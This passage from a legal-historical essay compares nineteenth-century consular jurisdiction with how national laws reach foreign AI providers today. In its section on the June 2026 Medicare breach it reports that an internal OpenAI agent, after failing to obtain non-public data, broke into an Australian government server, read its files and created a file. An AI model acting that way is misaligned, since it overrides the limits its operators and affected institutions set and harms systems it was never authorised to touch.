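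The largest of the disputes began in 1892, when the Japanese warship *Chishima* collided with the *Ravenna*, a steamer belonging to the British company P&O, and 74 of the 90 people on board the warship drowned. The Japanese government sued P&O in the British court in Yokohama. P&O wanted to counterclaim for the damage to its own ship, and the question of whether it could went to the British court in Shanghai and then to the Privy Council in London. The Privy Council decided for Japan, holding that a British court could not hear a claim against the Japanese emperor. But it also hinted that, if both ships were at fault, the court could withhold Japan's damages until Japan agreed to pay its share of P&O's. P&O settled for £10,000 and paid Japan's court costs. Japan had won on the law in its opponent's highest court, but doing so took nearly three years and the resources of a government.

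This does not prove that consular courts in China were equally fair. Britain had professional judges and a proper appeal system in both China and Japan, while part-time consuls from smaller powers often had neither. The Japanese government also sued on behalf of its poorer subjects. In one such case, a German merchant had to pay a $5 fine and $4.75 in medical costs for beating his workers.

### Foreign courts and the cost of credit

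A court can also help people who never use it, by making lending and trading less risky. Keller and Shiue (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War*, tested this for China. Since few direct records of interest rates existed, they inferred the rates from grain prices. A trader who buys rice at the harvest and sells it in the spring has money tied up for months, so the price has to rise enough to cover storage and interest. For example, if rice went from 100 to 106 over six months and storage cost 1, the interest was about 5 per cent for the half-year.

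An earlier version, *Capital Markets and Colonial Institutions in China* (2020), describes the data, which cover about 240 prefectures (administrative districts) for each year from 1821 to 1900. Keller and Shiue compared changes in interest rates in places where foreigners opened a port, customs station or consulate with changes elsewhere over the same period. About 30 prefectures had a Western presence by the end of the century, according to their VoxEU summary.

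Interest rates were more than a quarter lower in regions with a direct Western presence, so a rate of 8 per cent would have fallen below 6. Even 450 kilometres away, they were almost a tenth lower. The effect came mainly from consulates rather than ports, and was strongest where foreign powers exercised their legal privileges most fully. Keller and Shiue argue that the courts are a likelier explanation than an inflow of foreign capital, which would have had most effect around the ports.

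Keller and Shiue adjusted for the earlier characteristics that made a region attractive to foreigners, since foreigners may have put consulates in places that were already doing well. They found no sign that interest rates in those regions had already been falling faster than elsewhere. That makes it more likely that the foreign presence lowered rates. The effect of the courts themselves is less certain, because a consulate also brought diplomatic pressure and sometimes a gunboat.

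The defendant rule adds to the doubt, because a Chinese borrower who failed to pay a British lender answered to a Chinese magistrate, not a British judge. Keller and Shiue suggest that extraterritoriality (in the sense of exemption from local law) let British lenders enforce contracts in ways they knew, and they mention the firm Jardine, which lent to Chinese merchants against title deeds and shares. But the consulate may have helped such lenders more by sending an official to put pressure on the magistrate. Latter thought the result of a case against a Chinese defendant depended on whether the official or the magistrate was stronger.

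Many Chinese owners also used the privilege by paying foreigners to hold land and businesses for them, which kept officials from extracting irregular payments. Latter estimated that Chinese people owned about half the Shanghai land held in foreign names, and that half the civil suits in the city's Mixed Court involved no real foreign interest. This demand suggests that foreign protection was valuable, though partly because it helped owners avoid Chinese taxes.

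In the Ottoman Empire, European embassies sold this protection openly. In the eighteenth century they began to offer non-Muslim Ottoman subjects a licence called a *berat*, which exempted the holder from taxes and let him use European law. The economist Cihan Artunç collected the prices of British and French licences for *The Price of Legal Institutions* (2015) and found that they were high and differed by country. Some merchants bought several licences so that they could choose the court that suited them in each dispute. By the early 1800s licence holders had driven other groups out of the trade with Europe.

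These prices prove that merchants wanted the licences, but not that European law was better for Ottoman trade as a whole. The tax exemption alone was worth paying for, and so was the ability to switch courts when a rival could not. The embassies gained from selling the licences, and the holders gained from the trade they took over. Muslim merchants, who could not buy a licence, were among the likely losers.

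China's government probably lost too. Keller and Shiue used machine learning to classify reports of unrest in the official chronicle of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912. They found more protests by secret societies around the treaty ports, which they interpret as a sign that the state was losing its ability to enforce its rules. Protests measure that only indirectly, but if the interpretation is right, the foreign presence made credit cheaper and also weakened the government that would have had to build a better court system.

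### A promise with a condition

Britain promised in a 1902 treaty to give up its jurisdiction "when she is satisfied" with the state of Chinese laws, the arrangements for administering them, and other conditions, which the treaty did not specify. Japan and the United States made almost the same promise in 1903, and Sweden did in 1908. The treaties set no deadline and provided for no independent judge, so each power would decide for itself whether its privilege should end.

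China took the promise seriously. It started drafting new codes in 1904, brought a modern criminal code into force in 1912 and set up new courts with trained judges. In Paris in 1919 it offered to finish five codes by the end of 1924 and to open modern courts by then in every district where foreigners lived. In return it wanted the powers to agree that their jurisdiction would then end, but they did not accept.

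At the Washington Conference in 1921, Wang Chung-hui asked for a definite end date, with the powers withdrawing in stages before it. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, replied that the powers had already conceded the principle and the only question was the actual state of Chinese justice. The conference set up a commission to investigate. It should have met by May 1922 but first met in January 1926. China caused the first part of the delay by asking for time to translate its codes. According to the Chinese minister in Washington, France then held up the commission over an unrelated quarrel about payments in gold francs.

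The Commission on Extraterritoriality had members from China and twelve foreign powers. After 21 sessions it produced a unanimous report in September 1926, although Wang, who signed for China, noted that he did not accept all of its account of the facts. The commission found that China had made considerable progress with its courts, codes and prisons. But it also found that military officers disregarded people's civil rights, the courts were inefficient, and on many subjects there was no law that anyone could look up. Many existing laws were orders from the president or the justice ministry, which could change them at any time.

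It recommended that China protect its judges from interference by officials and soldiers, fund the courts properly, and replace the remaining magistrates' courts and old-style prisons. It also recommended that China complete its civil and commercial codes, revise the criminal code, and pass laws on banking, bankruptcy, patents, notaries and the compulsory purchase of land. Once China had "reasonably complied" with these recommendations, the powers would be justified in giving up their jurisdiction. They might consider doing so gradually, perhaps region by region, once China had made the most important reforms.

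The commission also recommended changes by the foreign powers. Until abolition, their courts should apply Chinese law as far as practicable, and their nationals should pay the Chinese taxes that the powers recognised as binding on them. Foreign officials should stop sitting in on cases against Chinese defendants in the modern courts. The powers should also stop Chinese-owned businesses from abusing foreign protection, register their own nationals regularly, and help carry out Chinese courts' judgments and warrants. With these recommendations, the commission conceded much of the Chinese case, including the complaints about taxes and warrants.

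The condition was hard to meet for several reasons. Even full compliance would not have entitled China to anything, because the Washington resolution left each power free to reject any recommendation. The powers were also judging a privilege that their own merchants enjoyed. The requirements also grew, from the five codes China had promised in 1919 to a list seven years later that included patent law and prison funding.

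The powers' concerns nevertheless had some basis. Rival armies controlled much of China in 1926, and in some provinces a foreigner could have faced a magistrate who took orders from a general. Adopting more legal codes would not have fixed that. Wang and others argued that the privilege itself contributed to the problem, because people who saw foreigners ignore the Chinese government had less reason to respect it. Hart had also thought that the privilege had a "disintegrating effect". Consular courts can hardly be blamed for the civil wars, but the powers were demanding a strong state while refusing it ordinary authority over foreigners, including the power to tax them.

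An agreement about AI could easily include a similar promise. A user state might accept a home-state rule until its own AI law was good enough. If the home state decided when it had reached that point, the user state would be in China's position in 1902. A fixed end date, which Wang asked for and did not get, would avoid the problem.

### How the privilege ended

Legal reform, nationalist pressure and changes in power all helped to end consular jurisdiction, but in different proportions.

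| Country | End of the privilege | Legal reform | Nationalist pressure | War or changed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaties that took effect in 1899 | New codes and courts before the end | Defeated compromises in the 1880s | Growing military strength |
| Turkey | Lausanne, 1923 | Much of it came afterwards | Strong | Victory over Greece in 1922 |
| Siam | In stages, including a 1920 treaty with the United States | Timetable depended on new codes | Weaker | Siam had joined the Allies in 1917 |
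| China | Treaties with Britain and the United States, 1943 | Codes mostly complete, courts uneven | Strong from the 1920s | Wartime alliance against Japan |

Japan comes closest to having passed the test, but its public would not accept foreign supervision of the reforms. In the 1880s its ministers were prepared to set up mixed courts and submit the new codes to the Western powers for approval. According to American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan*, popular anger over both ideas wrecked the negotiations, and several foreign ministers lost their posts. Japan then negotiated with each country separately. An American treaty of 1889 would have ended the consular courts in five years, but the new secretary of state, James G. Blaine, never sent it to the Senate. Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its courts five years later.

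Britain signed the treaty ending its consular courts in Japan shortly before Japan declared war on China, and the war with Russia began five years after the courts had closed. Victories in those wars therefore cannot explain why Britain agreed to give up the courts, although Kimura, reviewing *British Extraterritoriality in Korea, 1884-1910*, recalls that Japanese schools teach that they led to the recovery of sovereignty. Japan's growing strength before the wars may have helped.

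The Ottoman government declared the capitulations void in 1914 without waiting for anyone's approval, and the Allies accepted the abolition at Lausanne in 1923, after the Turkish nationalists won their war against Greece. Turkey's one concession, made in a separate declaration, was to employ European legal advisers for at least five years, choosing them from a list that the Permanent Court of International Justice would draw up from countries neutral in the First World War. The advisers would be Turkish officials under the minister of justice. Turkey adopted its new civil code, taken largely from Switzerland's, only in 1926.

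In Siam, now Thailand, the transfer was gradual. Its 1920 treaty with the United States put Americans under Siamese courts as soon as it took effect. Until five years after Siam had put all its legal codes into force, American officials could still remove a case from a Siamese court and try it themselves, a power known as evocation. This was the best-designed of the four transitions because the end date depended on Siam's own legal reforms, and the Americans could not postpone it by declaring themselves dissatisfied.

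Consular courts could also disappear without adequate local reform. Japan had obtained consular jurisdiction in Korea in 1876. When it annexed the country in 1910, it declared the Western powers' jurisdiction there over, as Fuess describes. Germany, weakened by defeat in the First World War, gave up its jurisdiction in China in 1921.

In *Legal Imperialism* (2010), which compares Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China, the political scientist Turan Kayaoğlu gives law the most weight in explaining abolition. According to *Schattenboxen*, Berchtold's (2011) review of the book, he argues that building a legal system on the European and American model created the precondition for abolition and for recognition as an equal state. This argument fits Japan well. The precondition may also hold for Turkey and China, which had both begun to build modern courts and codes, but it does not explain why Turkey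 achieved abolition twenty years before China.

The historian Pär Cassel, as summarised by Fuess, sees extraterritoriality less as a Western imposition than as a mixture of Western practice with an older East Asian order, in which people of different ethnic groups and ranks already came under different rules. If he is right, letting foreigners judge their own people may have seemed fairly normal at first. It became intolerable once Chinese and Japanese reformers wanted a single law for everyone in the country. Reform would then have mattered partly because it changed what people at home would accept, as well as what foreigners thought of the courts.

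In 1920 Willoughby proposed courts in which foreign judges would sit beside Chinese ones and gradually withdraw. By 1925 he thought the nationalist movement had grown so much that this was impractical, and he expected China to denounce the privilege of consular jurisdiction outright, as Turkey had done. The Nationalist government did announce that foreigners would come under Chinese law from 1 January 1930, but Britain and the United States did not accept this and China could not enforce it. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 then gave the government a more urgent problem.

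By the mid-1930s China had completed most of the codes on the commission's list, but the British and American courts were still sitting. Britain and the United States gave up their jurisdiction because of the war, in which they had been fighting Japan alongside China since December 1941. They signed it away in January 1943 without any finding that Chinese courts had met the 1926 standard. The Chinese government they signed with had no working courts in Japanese-occupied Shanghai.

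## Which state's law reaches an AI service run from abroad today?

The best-known judgment on how far a state's law extends arose from the abolition of consular jurisdiction in Turkey. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean and cut it in two, killing eight Turks. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds.

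Turkey and France took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague. France argued that Turkish courts had replaced the consular courts only because the Western powers had consented at Lausanne in 1923, and that this consent did not cover crimes committed outside Turkey. Aksünger (2022) quotes the French representative telling his Turkish counterpart, more bluntly, that France would not have objected to a British court prosecuting Demons, but that Turkey was "not a state entitled to do so".

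The court rejected this in 1927. The Lausanne treaty had abolished the capitulations "in every respect", so Turkey had the same jurisdiction as any other independent state. The ban on exercising power on another state's territory without permission did not bar the trial, because Turkey had tried Demons at home. The judges held that a state may apply its law in its own courts to what people did abroad unless some rule forbids it. They found no rule against this prosecution, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory.

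Turkey could arrest Demons because he was in Constantinople. If he had sailed home to Marseille, Turkish law would still have covered the collision, but Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him. A user state faces the same limit when an AI provider's staff never visit, since its law may cover the service but its police cannot arrest the staff abroad.

The judgment is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* objected to the idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. States later reversed the result for collisions on the high seas. Under a 1958 convention, and now under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute, not the victims' state.

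This is a modern home-state rule that excludes the other state's courts, much as consular jurisdiction did. International law therefore still allows such a rule if states agree to it by treaty.

### From aluminium to online services

The effects principle, which the *Lotus* court applied to a ship, became a tool for regulating foreign business in the *Alcoa* case of 1945. Aluminium producers from several European countries and Canada had set up a Swiss company to limit their output. From 1936 they counted sales to the United States towards their quotas, and members had to pay if they exceeded them. Judge Learned Hand's test required both intention and effect. The government had to prove that the producers intended to affect imports into the United States, and the Canadian company then had to show that there had been no effect.

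The US Supreme Court went further in 1993 in *Hartford Fire*, a case about London reinsurers who had allegedly agreed to restrict the insurance available in the United States. The reinsurers argued that British law allowed their conduct. The Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both. European courts moved more slowly, but in *Intel* (2017) the EU's highest court accepted that European competition law covers conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union.

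Krisch (2022), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, argues that this expansion has changed what jurisdiction is. He finds that states now regulate international business on the basis of slight connections, and that several states can have valid claims over the same conduct with no accepted order of priority. A few large economies then set most of the rules. Lawyers still describe jurisdiction, however, as a way of separating one state's sphere from another's, starting from territory. Krisch also notes that the effects principle remains contested, especially outside competition law. A state that relies on effects alone to regulate a chatbot therefore has a less certain claim than one that can also point to a sale or a service inside its borders.

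### What brings a foreign provider under the users' law

Most AI and data statutes do point to something inside the state's borders, usually an offer or a user.

| Law | What brings in a provider based abroad |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(1) | It places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, puts a system into service there, or runs or supplies a system whose output someone uses in the EU |
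| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 3(2) | It processes personal data in connection with offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or with monitoring their behaviour there |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4 | Its acts abroad affect the Korean market or users in Korea |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, Articles 2 and 20 | It provides generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China |
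| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | It makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | It makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians |

The AI Act's output trigger, which applies when an AI system's output is used in the EU, is the unusual one. Suppose a bank in Lisbon pays a company in Manila to score loan applicants with an AI system. The company sells no AI system in Europe, but the Act covers it because the bank uses the scores there. Without this trigger, a European business could avoid the rules by having the work done abroad and using the results at home.

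The trigger could catch much more than that. Under Article 2, it is enough that someone uses the output in the Union, while the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there. If a woman in Manila asks a local chatbot for a recipe and forwards it to her cousin in Madrid, the article taken literally covers the chatbot's provider, but the preamble's wording does not. The preamble's wording seems more sensible, and it is closer to *Alcoa*, where intention was part of the test.

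The GDPR has a similar safeguard. Under its preamble, there must be evidence that the company intended to serve Europeans, such as its use of a European currency or language that is not used in its own country. The fact that Europeans can open its website is not enough. The wording of the Korean test includes no such condition and does not require the effect to be substantial.

A provider within the AI Act's scope does not yet have to meet every duty in it. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind services like ChatGPT, include technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job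 applicants, are a poor guide to what binds a foreign provider now. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

China is the home state of many AI providers, but its main rules for chatbots apply according to where the users are rather than the provider's nationality. These measures cover services for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is, and let the authorities have non-compliant foreign services blocked. They do not cover what a Hangzhou company offers only to users in Brazil, though other Chinese laws still bind that company.

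California's SB 53, on the most powerful models, by contrast applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition does not depend on where the developers or their users are. Since several leading developers have their headquarters in California, the law operates largely as home-state regulation.

Countries also apply older kinds of regulation to chatbots. Since 9 March 2026, Australia has required internet services to prevent under-18s from seeing explicit content, according to *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026). The obligation covers ChatGPT and other chatbots, although their providers are mostly foreign.

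### Home law as an addition

Some laws do follow the provider. The most important for online services is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant did not extend to emails it stored in Dublin. Congress settled the dispute with the Act, which requires communication and cloud companies to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

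The Act's reach depends on whether the United States has jurisdiction over a company, not on the company's nationality, so a foreign company that does enough business there can also come under it. An American company cannot avoid the Act by using a foreign data centre. If an American provider kept a German user's chats in Frankfurt, an American court could still order it to hand them over.

The GDPR would also apply to those chats. Article 48 prevents European courts and authorities from recognising a foreign disclosure order unless an international agreement supports it, though the company may have other grounds for the transfer. The provider could therefore have to break either American or European law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for challenging orders that conflict with foreign law applies only when the user is a foreigner living abroad and the other country has a special agreement with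 the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

Export controls apply to the technology more than to the company. American export rules still apply to American-made chips and software after they leave the country, and to some foreign products made with American technology. Separate rules restrict what Americans may do abroad to help certain weapons and military programmes. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models (the numbers a model learns in training), but it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

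Under these laws, home law follows a business abroad, as it did under consular jurisdiction, but the business is also subject to local law. An American cloud company in Frankfurt cannot avoid a German court by arguing that only an American official may try it.

### An American agent in an Australian portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how the modern rules work when an AI system causes trouble in another country. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health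 insurance, and broke into it early on 19 June, Australian time.

In a later notice, OpenAI explained that the agent had found a way to make the server follow instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later.

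In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologises. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody has suggested that OpenAI or the American government ordered the intrusion.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). When journalists asked in November whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a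 Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The government has published the inquiry's recommendations but not its findings, so its legal reasoning remains unknown.

**Australian law.** Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. *Extradition and Cyber Crime*, by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, explains that the Code's computer offences also cover hackers overseas. Under the rule set out in the Attorney-General's Department's guide *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A*, it is enough that a result of the conduct occurs in Australia, even if the conduct itself took place entirely abroad. A new file on an Australian server is such a result. This rule puts the effects principle into statute, and it would apply equally to a company from Hangzhou.

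The Code gives foreign law a small role. A foreigner who acted entirely in another country has a defence if that country has no corresponding offence. The defence would not help OpenAI if it had run the agent in the United States, because unauthorised access is a crime there too. Prosecutors would also need the Attorney-General's consent to charge a foreign company over conduct entirely abroad.

Proving intention would be much harder. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. He said an agent is not a legal person and so cannot have the required intention or knowledge. A prosecutor would instead have to prove that the company had it, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI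 and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks* raises the same problem about earlier AI intrusions, and adds that investigators would struggle to collect evidence across borders.

The Code does let prosecutors prove a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Some criticisms of OpenAI could support such an argument. Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned when developers program them to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. But these criticisms suggest carelessness more than intention, and carelessness is not enough for the access offence.

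The government now wants to fill that gap. It accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, independent checks of models, and a duty to report incidents quickly, with legislation due in 2027. These plans would make the user state's law stricter for foreign providers, with no exemption for companies that comply with their home law.

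The incident also shows a weakness in rules that depend on a service having users, because the agent was not serving anyone in Australia. If it had broken into a Portuguese health portal instead, the EU's AI Act might not have covered it, because the Act generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Portugal's ordinary computer-crime law would have been a better basis for a case.

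**American law.** The United States could also prosecute. Its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, and a website open to researchers worldwide probably meets that test. The basic access offence again requires intention, so an American prosecutor would face much the same problem as an Australian one. The Act also lets victims, including government bodies, sue if their losses total at least $5,000, but they would have to prove that OpenAI broke the Act. Australia could instead sue for ordinary negligence in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It would then have to prove carelessness and a loss, but not a breach of the Act.

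An American court would have a clear advantage in gathering evidence, because it could order OpenAI's engineers to testify and the company to produce its internal logs. An Australian court would need American help to compel people in San Francisco. The two countries' agreement under the CLOUD Act lets Australian investigators request certain data directly from American companies, but it covers data held for users, so it probably doesn't reach OpenAI's records of its own training runs.

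If Australia had signed a treaty like those China signed with the United States, the defendant's nationality would determine which country's courts and law applied. OpenAI is an American company, so only American officials could try it, under American law. They might sit in Canberra, as the United States Court for China sat in Shanghai. An Australian official could attend and protest, but Australian judges could not decide the case, even though the server, the data and the injured agency were all in Australia.

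This might have made little difference to the verdict on the June breach. Both countries' laws prohibit unauthorised access and require intention, so a prosecution could have failed under either. Australia might even have had better access to the evidence.

Under present rules, a new Australian failure-to-prevent offence could bind OpenAI, whose agent had prompted it, from the day it came into force. Under the defendant rule, Australia could still legislate about AI agents, but the offence would not bind OpenAI unless American law adopted something similar. In 1878 the Chinese foreign office held that foreigners had to obey local law but that their own officials would punish them. That position would not help much, because an American judge looking for the closest American offence would probably choose the computer-crime statute, which requires intention.

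### Where two laws apply at once

States have mostly chosen to apply the law of the users' country to AI services. The EU, South Korea and China all impose duties on providers based on markets, users or effects within their borders, and California does so for chatbots. Providers' home states add their own requirements, but none of the laws described here exempts a provider from the law of its users' country.

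Two laws therefore often apply to the same provider. A Californian developer of a very large model has duties under both SB 53 and the AI Act if it sells the model in Europe. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law as a Hangzhou company and to the GDPR when it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. An American company whose agent breaks into an Australian server may come under the computer-crime laws of both countries.

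Under *Hartford Fire*, most of these overlaps are not conflicts, because the provider can comply with both laws by following the stricter one. This can be expensive, since the provider may need to prepare two sets of documents or run different versions of its service. The laws conflict when one state requires what another forbids, as when an American court orders the disclosure of chats that European law protects.

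Australia's plan for independent testing could produce another conflict between two countries' laws. If the United States revived its export controls on model weights, and Australia required a company to give the weights to Australia's testers, the company would need an American licence to obey Australian law. Without a licence, it might have to keep the model out of Australia.

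## Whose national is an AI service, and which home law would follow it?

The defendant rule worked only if people could tell a defendant's nationality. This was usually simple for individuals in the treaty ports, but a company's nationality depended on where its owners had registered it, and many owners chose a country with which they had little connection.

A business registered under the company law of Hong Kong, a British colony, counted as British in China's courts, whoever owned it. *Foreign Rights and Interests in China* quotes an American trade paper's report that Americans who wanted Chinese investors often took Hong Kong charters, which made their companies British subjects. Hundreds of Chinese-owned firms did the same, including banks and large department stores. If a Chinese customer sued one of these stores over goods sold in China, a British judge heard the case.

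Britain found this awkward, according to *Millard's Review*, a Shanghai weekly that Willoughby cites. British officials had to protect firms in which no Briton had a stake, and British courts had power over the company but not over its foreign directors. Britain first required most of the directors to be British, and some companies appointed figureheads. From October 1919, only a British subject living in China could manage such a company, and a breach could bring a daily fine or a winding-up order. The *Review* approved of the rule but noted that a Chinese firm could easily get round it by choosing a managing director from the many Chinese businessmen who were British subjects through living in Hong Kong.

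The United States treated the right to an American court separately from the right to American protection. In 1910 the secretary of state told the consuls that any company with an American charter was American in court, even if foreigners owned most of it. The government decided as a matter of policy whether to help the company in a dispute with Chinese officials. By the 1920s consuls registered a company only if it could show a substantial American financial interest and had an American officer living in China.

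Congress also wanted American businesses to stop using British charters. Under the China Trade Act of 1922, they could get a federal charter, with some tax relief, if most of the founders were American. Few found it attractive, because British companies in China still paid less tax. In 1925 Congress increased the relief and tightened the nationality test by requiring the president, the treasurer and most directors to be Americans living in China.

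Some foreign businesses did better without foreigners' exemption from Chinese law. R. C. Patterson, who represented American dye manufacturers, set up a company under Chinese law with Chinese partners after a senior manager at British-American Tobacco told him that his own firm would do so if it could start again. Patterson said in 1925 that the exemption had not helped the company.

European embassies in the Ottoman Empire sold licences that gave individuals a similar choice. These licences had grown out of the privileges of consular staff. *Beratlı Tüccar’dan Avrupa Tüccarı’na Selanik’te “Nizâm-ı Raiyyet” Arayışı* (2022), a study of merchants in Salonica, counts the post of consular interpreter among the institutions that people abused in the eighteenth century.

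Artunç and Saleh, in *The Demand for Extraterritoriality*, concluded from Egypt's censuses of 1848 and 1868 that local non-Muslims did not seek foreign protection to get more efficient courts. This test did not cover the other obvious motive, lower taxes. Several legal systems overlapped in Egypt, and protection reduced the doubt about which of them would govern a contract. An AI company might likewise choose a home state because its law is predictable, even if that law is not especially lenient.

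### Five tests for one chatbot

Suppose an Irish company, owned by an American group, provides a chatbot that advises people about medicines. The company's managers and engineers work in Singapore, where they decide what the chatbot may say, but they trained the model in Norway. A Brazilian pharmacy chain offers the chatbot to its customers, and one of them, in Chile, takes a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice. Chile has agreed to a home-state rule, so the patient needs to know which state is the chatbot's home.

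| Test | Home state | How the provider could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Ireland | Register a new company and transfer the service to it |
| Parent company | United States | Sell the Irish company or reorganise the group |
| Place of control | Singapore | Move the people who make the decisions |
| Place of training | Norway | Train a new model somewhere else |
| Deployer's nationality | Brazil | Offer the chatbot through a different business |

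American courts in China determined a company's nationality by where it was incorporated, and international law still relies heavily on that test. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim for the Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada. The patient can look up the place of incorporation in a public register. But the company may have nothing in Ireland except its registration, and then the test has the same weakness as a Hong Kong charter.

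Another option is to look at the parent company, much as the consuls demanded a substantial American interest. This works well when one group owns everything, but it would give no answer if investors from six countries each held a sixth of the shares. A takeover could also change the law protecting patients in Chile overnight.

The control test is close to Britain's 1919 rule. It is arguably the best way to identify the people who could have prevented the dangerous advice. It is also the hardest test for outsiders to apply, since a patient cannot easily find out who approved a change to the chatbot, and a company could appoint a figurehead in whichever country it preferred.

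The place of training has no real counterpart in the treaty ports. Its advantage is that a provider cannot change where it trained an existing model. However, if the model was trained in Norway, Norway's government may never have heard of the chatbot. And if engineers later adapted the model in Singapore using medical records, the chatbot would have two places of training.

One test would give an AI service the nationality of its deployer, the business that puts the chatbot in front of users. This fits the old practice well, because a British importer in Shanghai answered to a British judge regardless of whether his goods came from Manchester or Chicago. A patient using a pharmacy's chatbot would also know the pharmacy's name. The drawback is that the same model would be Brazilian in one pharmacy's app and Mexican in another's, and possibly neither pharmacy would understand how it worked.

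A treaty could combine two of these tests, somewhat as the United States did in 1910. The patient would use the company's place of incorporation to identify whom to sue and where. The company could rely on the law of that state only if it also proved that the people in control worked there. Otherwise, Chilean law would apply. The Irish company would fail the second test because its managers are in Singapore. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the information about who controls it and where they work.

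### Which American law?

If the treaty used the parent company as its test, American law would govern the chatbot, and the patient would face the second difficulty that American judges had in Shanghai. Congress had told them to apply "the laws of the United States" and, where those were deficient, the common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions). But the states, not Congress, make most of the law on everyday matters.

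The common law was not much help either, because each U.S. state had its own version. The court in Shanghai decided that Congress must have meant the common law of the American colonies at independence. *Colonialism Without Colonies* (Ruskola 2008) quotes a Shanghai lawyer who was amazed that the court was supposed to apply that law to modern conditions in China.

The Biddle case resolved this problem. In May 1906 C. A. Biddle let one floor and the veranda of a Shanghai building for 6,000 taels to a Chinese firm, which planned to run gambling tables there during the autumn races. The municipal authorities had banned gambling, and both sides knew that the plan depended on their relenting. The United States Court for China convicted Biddle of obtaining money by false pretences and sentenced him to a year in jail. On appeal, he argued that this was not a crime under the common law or the laws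 of the United States.

No general federal statute covered Biddle's case. In *Biddle v. United States*, De Haven (1907) explained for the appeals court that there could not be one, because punishing such frauds within a state was that state's business. He still found two grounds for treating such fraud as a crime in China. England had made it an offence in 1757, early enough for the American colonies to inherit the rule. Congress had also made it a crime in Alaska and the District of Columbia, which it governed directly, and De Haven held that this made it an offence against the laws of the United States.

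Biddle still went free, because the offence required a lie about the past or present, and he was charged over a statement about what the authorities would do in future.

The judges in Shanghai, who had once had too little law to apply, now had statutes that conflicted. For false pretences, the Alaskan code set a prison term of one to five years, while the District of Columbia's maximum was three. In 1912 the court declared that it did not have to follow the penalties in either code. It adopted some rules for choosing between statutes. A general act of Congress prevailed over a local one, and a newer local act prevailed over an older one.

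The second rule favoured the District's code, which was slightly newer, but Judge Charles Lobingier often preferred Alaska's, because Congress had written it for "a primitive, frontier community" and he thought this suited China. In divorce cases the court took the grounds from the District's code and the residence requirement from Alaska's. It also kept using Alaska's company law after Alaska had repealed it, until 1925, when Congress stopped new companies from using it.

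Willoughby lists four sources that an American judge in China had to consult: acts of Congress, the common law, special decrees and regulations, and Chinese law. The regulations could override acts of Congress. For example, a losing defendant owed 12 per cent interest on the judgment under the consular regulations, although the District of Columbia's code set 6 per cent.

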